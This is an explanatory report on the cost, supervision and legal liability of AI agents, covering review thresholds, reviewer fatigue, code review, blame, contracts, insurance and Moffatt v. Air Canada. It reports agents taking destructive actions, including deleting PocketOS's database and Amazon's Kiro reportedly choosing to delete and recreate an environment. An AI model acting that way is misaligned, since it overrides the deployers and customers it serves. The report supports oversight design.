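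The loss from missed errors is the hardest part to estimate. An error that happens once in 100,000 cases and costs $1 million adds $10 to the average cost of a case, but a trial of 1,000 cases would probably not contain one. The deletion of PocketOS's database was an error of this kind. Enforced limits and separate backups protect against such errors better than a more careful estimate does, because they reduce the loss even if the deployer has misjudged how likely the error is.

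A deployer that runs its own model also pays for hardware (*H*) and security staff (*S*) each month, however little the agent does. With *N* cases a month, this adds *(H + S)/N* to the cost of each case, while *A* falls to little more than the cost of electricity. Self-hosting is cheaper only if the added cost is smaller than the saving in *A*. Doubling the number of cases halves the fixed cost per case, provided the hardware can handle them, so on cost alone self-hosting suits a busy hospital group better than a small clinic. *H* should include spare capacity for busy hours. *S* should include time spent on updates, prompt-injection filters and log reviews, some of which a hosted service includes in its price.

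### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if it saves more time or money than it takes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through an example in which a language model reviews draft briefs for a client. When the reviewer checked the drafts too little, it saved 21 minutes per draft, but a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. The reviewer's instructions counted each such error as 600 minutes of later work, which averages 135 minutes per draft. Skipping the checks would have saved time overall only if an error led to less than about 95 minutes of work. The study tested one reviewing model, with the times for checks and errors written into its prompt, so the method is more useful than the figures.

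The same work gives a rule for deciding when to stop reviewing. The deployer works out the error rate *q* below which a check costs more than it saves, then stops after about *3/q* audits in a row without an error. If the true error rate were *q*, the chance of finding no error in *n* cases would be *(1 − q)* to the power of *n*, which falls to about 5% when *n* reaches *3/q*, so a clean run that long would be unlikely unless the true rate was lower.

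If a check takes 21 minutes and an error loses the deployer 600 minutes, *q* is 3.5% and the deployer needs about 86 clean audits. One drafting model in the study made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so at those stakes nobody needed to review its work. If an error lost ten times as much time, the deployer would need about 860. The count applies only to the kind of task audited, and a deployer should restart it after changing the model.

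Another way to save money is to run a cheap check first and send only the cases it flags to full review. According to *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), this pays only if the cheap check costs less than the full reviews it avoids. Suppose 500 of 10,000 cases contain an error, and the cheap check catches 90% of the errors but wrongly flags 10% of the good cases. It then sends 450 faulty and 950 good cases to full review, or 14% of the total, so it saves money if it costs less than 86% of what a full review costs. However, it misses 50 faulty cases, and the deployer has to include the losses from those in the total cost.

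The cost of supervision also depends on how long staff spend on each flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. In one method, staff review whole categories of risky cases. The other combines this review with flags from an AI system. Where both methods reached the target, category review alone cost a median of 8.0 times as much as the combination if staff spent 2.5 minutes on each flag, but 4.2 times as much if they spent ten. In the simulation, a false flag takes as long to check as a true one. A deployer can measure the time per flag in an afternoon, and should do so before buying a tool that produces flags.

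### Choosing the cheapest policy that is reliable enough

Many deployers, especially in medicine, can't put a price on an error, but they can decide how reliable the work has to be. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY) for finding the cheapest form of oversight that meets a chosen reliability target.

The agent first works through past cases with known answers and states how confident it is in each result. The deployer then tries different confidence thresholds. Results at or above the threshold go through without review, and the rest go to a person. For each threshold, the deployer calculates two things:

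*Reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted results + share reviewed × accuracy after review*

*Cost per case = running cost + share reviewed × cost of a review*

For example, if the agent keeps 70% of cases and gets 85% of them right, and reviewers get 90% of the rest right, reliability is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.90, or 86.5%. The deployer picks the cheapest threshold that reaches the target. It can compare all thresholds using one set of recorded runs, because review starts only after the agent has finished. If people could step in midway, the agent's later actions would change, and the deployer would have to run or simulate each policy separately.

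The deployer then tests the chosen threshold, unchanged, on cases that were not used to choose it, because a threshold that looks best on one set of cases may have done so partly by luck. The threshold passes only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval reaches the target.

When Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds that exceeded the target by five percentage points on the first set, 95% of the policies they tried passed this test on the new cases, compared with 46% without the margin. A deployer that skips the second test could therefore easily adopt a policy that misses the target.

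### The trial on clinical audits

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 750 clinical audits with 16 AI systems. In one audit, the agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to find the relevant blood tests, apply the clinical definition and answer yes, no or one of two kinds of "cannot determine". The researchers used half of the cases to choose the thresholds and the other half to test them.

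On the first half, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the right answer in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Despite this similar accuracy, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases to meet a 76% target, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Assuming a review costs $10, human review for 10,000 audits would cost $39,200 with GPT-5.4 and $29,600 with Sonnet 5.

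The trial does not assign a dollar cost to a review. It treats running cost and review cost as constant across cases, so the cheapest policy for a given agent is the one with the least review. A deployer comparing two agents also has to include their running costs. The $9,600 difference amounts to 96 cents per audit, so Sonnet 5 would lose its advantage if it cost over 96 cents more per audit to run than the other agent.

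No clinician reviewed the cases that the agents passed on. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, whichever cases the threshold selected. That may be optimistic, since cases that make the agent unsure may also be hard for a person. They repeated the calculation with other accuracy rates, and the difference between the two agents depended heavily on how accurate the reviewer was. The amounts below again assume $10 a review and 10,000 audits.

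| Assumed accuracy of reviewers | Review cost with GPT-5.4 | Review cost with Sonnet 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $68,800 | $41,600 | $27,200 |
| 85% | $49,900 | $29,600 | $20,300 |
| 90% | $39,200 | $29,600 | $9,600 |
| 95% | $29,300 | $25,600 | $3,700 |
| 100% | $27,200 | $25,600 | $1,600 |

The choice between these agents hardly affects the cost of supervision if reviewers are perfect. But if reviewers are right 80% of the time, nine of the 16 agents could meet the target only by sending every case to a person, which would save no review. A deployer should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy before putting much effort into comparing agents.

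The two agents were also less evenly matched on the second half of the cases. The accuracy that Chatrath and colleagues report for each kind of answer implies that Sonnet 5 was right in about 75% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in about 69%. With only 375 cases, chance could explain part of that gap. The thresholds came from the first half, where the agents were nearly equal, so the argument for choosing an agent by its confidence as well as its accuracy still holds.

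A 76% target allows many errors. At the chosen thresholds, estimated reliability was 85.6% for Sonnet 5 and 82.8% for GPT-5.4, or about 1,440 and 1,720 wrong results in 10,000 audits. If a wrong result costs the hospital more than about $34, GPT-5.4's 280 extra errors cost more than the $9,600 difference in review costs. Without review, Sonnet 5 would have made about 2,480 errors, so its $29,600 of review prevents about 1,040 errors at $28 each, a very good price for preventing most clinical errors.

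Some systems were hard to supervise efficiently because of how they reported confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and none of them worked as a threshold short of reviewing every case. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 needed review of only 10.9% of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed the final test because the lower end of the range for that estimate was 72.5%.

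Chatrath and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, which sent every "cannot determine" answer to a person, regardless of the agent's confidence, and used the threshold for the rest. Across all targets and systems, this required review of 48.9% of cases on average, compared with 53.0% for confidence alone. They had expected the rule to waste reviewers' time, but the agents were often wrong when they gave such answers. A deployer should look for similar warning signs in its own records, such as a supplier or type of form that often causes mistakes.

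Requiring a sound method as well as a correct answer makes supervision more expensive. The agents made a serious procedural error in 21.9% of runs, though some of those runs still reached a correct answer. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

The READY trial assumes that a reviewer is as accurate on the last case of the day as on the first. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, who stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session, give reason to doubt this. Emre Turan, an independent researcher, built a simulation for *Oversight Has a Capacity* in which the reviewer gets tired. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

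*r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − K))*

Here *n* is the number of reviews so far and *K* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every problem up to the 25th review. The chance of catching a problem then falls by two percentage points with each further review, reaching 50% at the 50th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Asking a reviewer about every action can let more dangerous actions through than asking about only some. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly through the day. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees all 100 catches between five and six of the dangerous ones, because most of them arrive after the reviewer's performance has begun to decline. More than four go ahead. If a filter instead selects 50 actions for review, including nine of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches about eight. About two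 dangerous actions then go ahead, including the one the filter let through.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 agent actions, chosen to be difficult, and labelled 83 of them too risky to run without approval. A language model or fixed rules scored the risk of each action, and the simulated reviewer saw those that scored above a threshold.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions reviewed at the best setting | Dangerous actions let through at the best setting | Dangerous actions let through when the reviewer sees everything |
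|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result comes from a simulation with no human reviewers, and it follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. If the formula described a reviewer who never tired, asking about everything would catch everything. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study with real reviewers to measure the decline. The capacity, the rate of decline and the 20% floor are all assumptions. The model also sets a fresh reviewer's accuracy too high, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

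The advantage of asking less also depends on the filter. If the 50 actions in the example were selected at random, they would include only five of the dangerous ones, and between five and six dangerous actions would go ahead, which is worse than asking about everything. A deployer should therefore cut the number of prompts only if it has evidence that its filter picks out dangerous actions.

Sharing the work is safer when the filter is poor. In the same example, two reviewers who each see half of the 100 actions catch almost nine of the ten dangerous ones, although the total number of reviews is the same. This result also follows from the assumed decline, but sharing the work costs little to try. The deployer can compare how many known errors people catch early and late in a shift, and set the shift length accordingly.

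### The review bottleneck in programming

A software company can use AI agents to increase its output much faster than it can find people to review the extra work. One study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company gave its developers commercial AI tools without a spending limit.

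By April 2026, monthly code changes per active developer had roughly doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. The total number of changes was 3.1 times as high as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do. The company coped mainly by giving more of the work to automated reviewers.

| Code changes that received | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
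|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so the figures do not prove that they stopped paying attention. But they evidently did not find more time for detailed reviews when the workload grew.

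The changes that still got a detailed review had to wait. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from the first saved edit to completion. That figure peaked at about 114 hours in 2025 and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Overall delays fell in 2026 because more changes bypassed detailed review. A manager who looked only at average speed could have concluded that the bottleneck was gone.

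AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same developer. They received slightly more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. He and colleagues see this as a sign that reviewers spent more effort on them, though the AI-written changes may have been more complex in ways the study did not measure.

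The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise after human review declined. This is some evidence that quality did not collapse, but the lost reviews may still have been useful, because the measure misses unnoticed defects and hard-to-maintain code, which can take more than a few months to cause trouble. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

At April's level of spending, Claude Code cost about $19 per code change. A 15-minute review by a developer whose time costs $80 an hour comes to $20. On those assumptions, a budget that covers only the AI tools leaves out about half the cost of a reviewed change.

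Software companies disagree about how to respond. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human review as the obstacle to faster development and another that wants a person to remain accountable at every step. The company StrongDM forbids human code review in the instructions it gives its agents. He et al. recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output. They also advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to track the code that nobody reads any more. This selective approach is more sensible for most deployers, because an error in a payment system costs far more than one in an internal report.

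### Loss of skill

A one-year budget can also miss a cost that builds up slowly. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise agents gradually lose the skills that supervision requires. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that as a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice but still has to step in when something unusual and difficult happens. New staff may be affected more than experienced staff, because they may never learn to do the work they are supposed to check.

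The READY trial gives an idea of what this could cost. If the reviewers' accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, the hospital using Sonnet 5 would have to review 41.6% of its audits instead of 29.6% to meet the same target. For 10,000 audits at $10 a review, that is an extra $12,000. Nobody has shown that supervising agents would lower accuracy by that much, but even a smaller decline would add to the hospital's costs every year.

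Evidence for the decline is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people who used AI became less vigilant, thought less critically or relied on it too much, but they offer no measurement of how the skills of people who supervise agents change over several years. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while the user of an agent has to authorise a chain of actions as it happens. That explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it does not establish how fast skills will fade.

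Better explanations from the agent would help only partly, because the overseer needs the same fading skills to judge whether they are right. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, rotate between tasks, take enforced breaks and share long periods of supervision. These measures take staff time. A reviewer who works without the agent for half a day each month spends about 2.5% of their working hours doing so. For five reviewers at $40 an hour, that comes to $800 a month, which the deployer should include in the cost of supervision from the start.

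They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's work to see whether the overseer notices them. This would give a deployer the figure that the READY trial had to assume. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones, as *Counting the Bandages* warns, so they should resemble mistakes the agent has made.

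Testing people this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could reuse the results to judge individual performance. Reviewers who fear this may hunt for planted errors and pay less attention to everything else. The deployer can reduce the risk by telling staff about the tests beforehand and using the results only to decide when people need a break, more training or a smaller workload.

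## Assigning responsibility within and between organisations

After a costly mistake, an investigator can usually find out who approved the agent's action. The deployer also needs to know who or what caused the error, who could have prevented it, and who has agreed to bear the loss. These may be different people or companies.

Suppose the expenses agent reads $190 on a hotel receipt as $1,900, the employee clicks "confirm" and the employer pays. The employee could have prevented the overpayment by looking at the receipt, the accounts department by requiring a second check above $1,000, and the developer by showing a photo of the receipt next to the amount. If the hotel received the correct sum and the employee has left, the employer bears the loss unless a contract or an insurance policy shifts it. Disciplining the employee would not change the accounts department's rules or the developer's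 display.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and the cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and an indirect reading suggested too much water, so the operators switched off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Within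 two weeks, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse. But the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe, and the designers had built a control room that gave the operators wrong information. An inquiry that blamed only the operators would have left these problems in place.

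Someone who approves an agent's actions can end up in the same position. In an example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a medical chatbot recommends a drug the patient should not take, and people blame the nurse for not catching the error. But an approver who had a clear prompt, enough time and the power to refuse, and who approved the action without reading it, shares responsibility for the result and is not a moral crumple zone.

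Overseers with no real choice also feel less responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software greyed out unsafe options, so that each participant could choose from six, four, two or one of the six actions. In the last emergency every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one. People with a single option felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, but did not hold the system's developer more responsible. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference.

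The participants were not trained overseers, no real drone was at stake, and the study measured how responsible they felt rather than their actual responsibility. People with one option also made better decisions, because the software always left the right option available when there was one, so a deployer may have good reason to restrict choice. Still, a prompt that lets the employee only confirm or leave the task unfinished is close to the single-option condition. Letting the employee correct the $1,900 gives them a useful alternative.

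### Shared oversight or a single responsible party

Passi and Singh want developers and deployers to share the work of oversight instead of leaving it to the user. They criticise OpenAI's July 2025 announcement of ChatGPT's agent mode, which assured users that "you're always in control". Users can control an agent only as far as the developer has built controls and their employer gives them time to use those controls.

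Under their recommendations, a developer would let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and would explain what each setting does. It would also adapt the amount of detail to the user, since an expert on a high-stakes task may need the full record while a novice needs alerts and a short summary. The deployer would secure access to records, give overseers time and authority, and supplement individual checks with reviews by teams and the whole organisation.

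This division makes sense because an employer cannot add a missing display to someone else's product, and a developer cannot reduce a reviewer's workload, but Passi and Singh did not test whether the division reduces errors. Shared responsibility can also become diffuse, as it did among the AI agents in the sepsis experiment, so the parties have to agree on specific duties.

Others think that whoever grants an agent access is responsible for how the agent uses it. Some programmers made this argument about PocketOS after the deletion. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) places responsibility entirely on the people who configure the agent, so that a company cannot use the agent's apparent autonomy as an excuse.

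*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also opposes shifting responsibility to a reviewer, here one who checks 300 of an agent's proposals a day. Human review is the deployer's precaution, and the deployer remains accountable when it fails. If such a reviewer approves harmful proposals, that is evidence of badly designed oversight. According to the book, no court has yet divided responsibility between an agent's reviewer and its principal, the party on whose behalf it acts.

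Holding the deployer responsible is simple for outsiders, because a customer whose booking disappears does not have to find out whether the model, the harness or an employee was at fault. The rule works less well inside a company if "whoever grants access" means the engineer who entered a setting. That engineer may have accepted a supplier's default, or may have received no warning of what a token could do, as PocketOS's founder says happened to him. Blaming the engineer would only move the crumple zone from the person who approves actions to the person who configures the agent.

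The deployer can combine the two views by answering to outsiders for all the access it has granted, while dividing the work of prevention among its staff and suppliers according to what each can control.

### The AWS interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an interruption that press reports tied to Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro. The Financial Times first reported the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes that account and Amazon's reply. Amazon also published a statement and gave further details to the trade magazine CRN for *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

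| Point in dispute | Press account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error: a misconfigured role gave an employee broader permissions than expected |
| Extent | 13 hours, mainly affecting China | A brief interruption to one service in one of two mainland China regions |
| Kiro's part | The agent's action led to the interruption | A coincidence, since any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem |
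| Other incidents | At least the second in recent months to involve Amazon's AI tools | No second event affected AWS |

The service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. Amazon says that no customer contacted it about the interruption.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines, because the press account describes the action that interrupted the service and Amazon explains why that action was possible. Amazon is right that an employee with the same permissions could have done the same damage by hand, but an employee might not have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon does not say in its statement who or what made that choice.

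Amazon also points out that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action. In its statement, Amazon does not say whether the engineer had changed this default or had approved the deletion. If the engineer approved it, both human approval and the access controls failed. If Kiro did not ask, the only "user error" was an earlier decision about permissions.

Both accounts come from people with a stake in how the events are seen. The press relied on anonymous employees, one of whom called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so blaming a user protects its product. Engadget also reports that Amazon's leadership had set a target of 80% weekly use for the tool. Managers who press their staff to use an agent share responsibility for making its access safe.

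After the interruption, Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. The review addresses the cause Amazon names, and it should also limit agents that work with an engineer's permissions. The change is sensible whichever account is right, because one person's mistake with an access role should not be enough to take down a service.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website within a week. In one of them, customers could not check out or access their accounts for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Fortune (2026) describes an internal email about requiring more senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

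Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that in this case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon has since updated its internal guidance. But a later Fortune article (2026) says that an internal document originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that this reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss them. Outsiders cannot settle either dispute, because Amazon holds the logs. A deployer can avoid such doubts about its own investigations by keeping every version of an incident report.

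### What an internal assignment must contain

A company should hold an overseer responsible only for what it has enabled them to do. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) similarly calls for people who answer for results in public offices to have discretion to make decisions as well as a reason to fear punishment. Someone in a moral crumple zone has reason to fear punishment but lacks that discretion.

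Passi and Singh therefore consider appointing a responsible person insufficient on its own. The following assignment for the expenses agent turns their recommendations into duties that a company could write down. The names and limits are examples.

| Element | What the company decides in advance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Who answers for the agent, and who takes over when that person is away | The head of accounts, with a named deputy |
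| Authority to stop | Who may halt the agent, revoke its credentials, order a rerun or reject a result | Anyone in accounts may stop it, but only the owner may restart it |
| Time and training | How many hours the work takes, and what a reviewer must know | At most 60 claims a day per reviewer, who must know the expense policy |
| Access to records | Which logs the overseer can read, how long they last, and what suppliers must hand over | Receipts and action logs for a year, and supplier records within two days of a request |
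| Duty to report | What counts as an incident, who must report it, to whom and how soon | Any wrong payment or unauthorised action, to the owner on the same day |

The owner should be a person, not a department or committee. The owner does not have to do all the reviewing, but must make sure somebody does. Letting many people stop the agent is safer than letting many people restart it, since a needless stop usually does less harm than a wrong payment.

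A manager can check whether the time allowed for review is realistic by multiplying the number of proposals by the time each one takes. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median time with the clearest prompt was about 33 seconds. At that rate, the reviewer with 300 proposals a day would need two and three-quarter hours without a break. At three minutes each, the figure assumed earlier for an expense claim, the reviewer would need 15 hours. A manager who assigns that much work is in effect deciding that many of the proposals will go unread.

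Passi and Singh recommend making adoption conditional on access to the supplier's records and the right to an independent assessment, so that an investigation does not depend on the supplier's goodwill. They also want incident reports to cover more than security breaches. A correct total reached by an unsound method, as in the fruit-fly study, should also be reported.

After the Binance theft, Ori Segal recommended promising not to punish honest reports. The same promise would suit reports of agent errors. The company can still act against someone who hides a mistake or repeatedly ignores the rules.

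### What the contracts say about losses

A supplier that causes an error may still owe the deployer very little if their contract includes a liability cap, which limits how much one party must pay the other. An indemnity obliges one party to cover certain claims that outsiders make against the other.

Under Anthropic's commercial terms, neither side is responsible for indirect losses such as lost profits or lost data, and total liability cannot exceed what the customer paid Anthropic in the previous 12 months. This description comes from *Limitation of Liability Cap*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. ConductAtlas classes such clauses as common and counts them on 285 of 352 platforms.

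For example, a company that pays $500 a month could recover at most $6,000. If the agent deleted records that cost $80,000 to reconstruct, the company would bear at least $74,000 itself. It might recover nothing, because the terms exclude indirect losses and list lost data as an example. The exclusion applies to both sides, but the agent works on the customer's systems, so the customer is more likely to suffer such a loss.

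A separate record from ConductAtlas (2026) lists a clause under which business customers indemnify Anthropic, which adds to the deployer's risk. The deployer should have a lawyer check whether the liability cap also limits this duty. If it does not, the deployer could owe Anthropic an unlimited sum, even though its own claims against Anthropic are capped.

Individual users have a different contract, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which Anthropic says also governs Claude Code and Claude Cowork on its Free, Pro and Max plans. In the version ConductAtlas (2026) recorded in May, the user's indemnity extends to "the materials, or the actions", and to products the user develops with the service. "Actions" presumably includes what an agent does for the user. A freelance programmer who runs Claude Code on a client's server under an individual plan might therefore have to cover a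 claim the client brings against Anthropic, as well as answer to the client directly.

An agent often depends on several suppliers, each with its own terms, as the agent at PocketOS did. For each supplier, the deployer should list the liability cap, the excluded losses, any indemnity and the deadline for claims. The deployer may find that no supplier would pay for the accident it is most concerned about.

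Large customers can try to negotiate a higher cap. Small ones usually have to accept the standard terms, so they should plan to bear any serious loss themselves. A separate backup is worth more to them than a claim against the supplier. The deployer's obligations to its own customers and other outsiders depend on its agreements with them and on the law, not on these contracts.

### Insurance

Insurance can cover some of the loss that suppliers refuse to bear, but a deployer's existing policies may not. The insurance broker EPIC Brokers (2025) warns that traditional policies assume human oversight, including technology errors-and-omissions insurance (which covers faulty professional services), cyber insurance and product liability insurance. When an agent completes tasks without review, their coverage becomes unclear.

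EPIC also reports a nascent market in which some insurers are trying out AI additions to existing policies, or new products for "algorithmic accountability". Insurers that cover company directors against claims over their decisions have begun to ask about AI at renewal. As a broker, EPIC has an interest in pointing out gaps that its clients might pay to fill, but an unclear policy is still a problem for a deployer that has to make a claim.

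AI agents are hard to insure partly because liability insurance depends on who is legally at fault. Douglas explains in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that AI makes it harder to show that someone should have foreseen the harm, or that a human action led to it. If an insurer cannot predict how such disputes will end, it will struggle to set a price and may prefer to exclude the risk.

The deployer can ask its insurer in writing about a few specific incidents, and whether the policy would cover the deployer's own loss, claims by outsiders, or both in each case. The list should include a deletion by an agent that used valid credentials, with no attacker involved, because a policy written for break-ins may not cover it. It could also include a payment to the wrong supplier, a prompt injection that leaks customer records, and an outage at the company that hosts the model.

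The deployer also has to describe its supervision accurately to its insurer. If it says that a person approves every action, but an automated reviewer decides most of them, the insurer may dispute a claim. The same risk arises if the deployer changes its settings partway through the policy year, or if a product update changes them by default.

### Agents from several organisations

The owner of an agent can stop it, read its logs and change its permissions, but usually cannot do these things to another company's agent. Suppose the expenses agent disputes a hotel bill, and the hotel's agent answers with a corrected invoice. The expenses agent treats this as a new bill and pays it as well. Both agents have followed their instructions, and the double payment results from how the two sets of instructions interact.

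The hotel could have prevented the duplicate payment by marking the invoice as a replacement, and the company could have prevented it by checking the booking number before paying. Each organisation's log contains only part of the exchange. If the agents keep exchanging corrections overnight, either organisation can end the loop by stopping its own agent. Without an agreement, however, neither can make the other repay money or hand over records.

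*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes such cases by how many rules the organisations share. Under "singular governance", one organisation controls every agent, as in an insurer's internal system for processing claims. That organisation can test and shut down the whole system.

Under "federated governance", several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and accept its rules. Their interests may conflict, and none of them can change the whole system alone. If the hotel and the company both used a booking platform, its operator could require a booking number on every invoice, keep a complete log and suspend an agent that caused trouble.

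In "open environments", agents interact over public infrastructure with no central authority. The expenses agent might deal with a hotel agent it has never encountered and whose owner it cannot identify. Reid and colleagues warn that failures in these environments can affect large populations of agents, and that some controls require public infrastructure or collective action. A deployer cannot supply these controls by supervising its own agent more closely.

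The report is a framework for analysis and does not measure how often such failures happen. Its practical advice is to work out which of these settings an agent operates in, choose controls that are available there, and decide whether to deploy the agent at all. A company can move from one setting to another without noticing, for instance when a supplier starts using an agent instead of an employee to answer its emails.

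Companies that know each other can divide responsibility in a contract. They should exchange the name of someone who can stop each agent at any hour, use a common transaction number in their logs and set a deadline for reporting incidents. They should also agree who repays money sent in error, since the logs may never show that one agent alone was at fault. A deployer dealing with an unknown counterparty can rely only on the limits it enforces itself. For example, the expenses agent could collect invoices from any hotel but pay only those that match a booking in the company's own records.

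## Legal liability for an agent's errors

Supplier contracts and insurance divide a loss among companies that have planned for it. A customer who loses money through an agent's mistake usually has no contract with the developer and does not know which employee approved the action. If the deployer refuses to pay, the customer needs legal grounds for a claim and a defendant who can pay damages.

### Four routes to a claim

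A contract claim is usually the simplest. The customer has to show that the deployer promised something and did not provide it. It rarely matters whether an employee, a spreadsheet or an AI agent caused the failure. But normally only the parties to a contract can sue under it, and its terms may limit what they can recover.

People who have no contract with the defendant can still sue for negligence. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused their loss. In California, people are liable for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill" (California Legislature, 2025). When an agent caused the harm, the dispute will mostly be about how a careful deployer would have tested, limited and supervised it. Many legal systems are reluctant to award negligence damages for financial loss that involves no injury or property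 damage. This is a serious obstacle, because a mistaken order or payment often causes only financial loss.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. It developed for physical goods, and lawyers have long argued about whether software counts as a product.

The law of agency applies when one person authorises another, the agent, to act on their behalf. If a purchasing manager orders 500 chairs, her employer has to pay for them. The employer may have to pay even when she exceeded her authority, if its own conduct gave the seller good reason to believe she was authorised. Employers are also liable, under a related rule, for harm that employees carelessly cause in the course of their work.

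### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent has to be a person, either a human being or an organisation such as a company. Agents agree to act for someone, owe that person loyalty and can be sued if they exceed their authority. An AI agent is not a legal person. It can't own money, so a judgment against it would be worthless even if a court were willing to give one. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that judges often consult, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

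The deployer is bound by what the software does. Under California's law on electronic transactions, two programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about or reviewed what they did. A company therefore can't escape an order merely because its AI agent placed it overnight.

The deployer of an AI agent is in one respect worse off than the employer of a human agent. If a purchasing manager makes a deal without authority, the seller may be able to claim against her personally, and her employer may be able to recover part of its loss from her. The deployer of an AI agent can seek to recover its loss only from the developer or another supplier, whose contract probably limits the claim.

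### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known early case is about a chatbot's bad advice. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which excluded requests made after travel.

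Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto and later a return ticket, and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay. Moffatt took the claim, without a lawyer, to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

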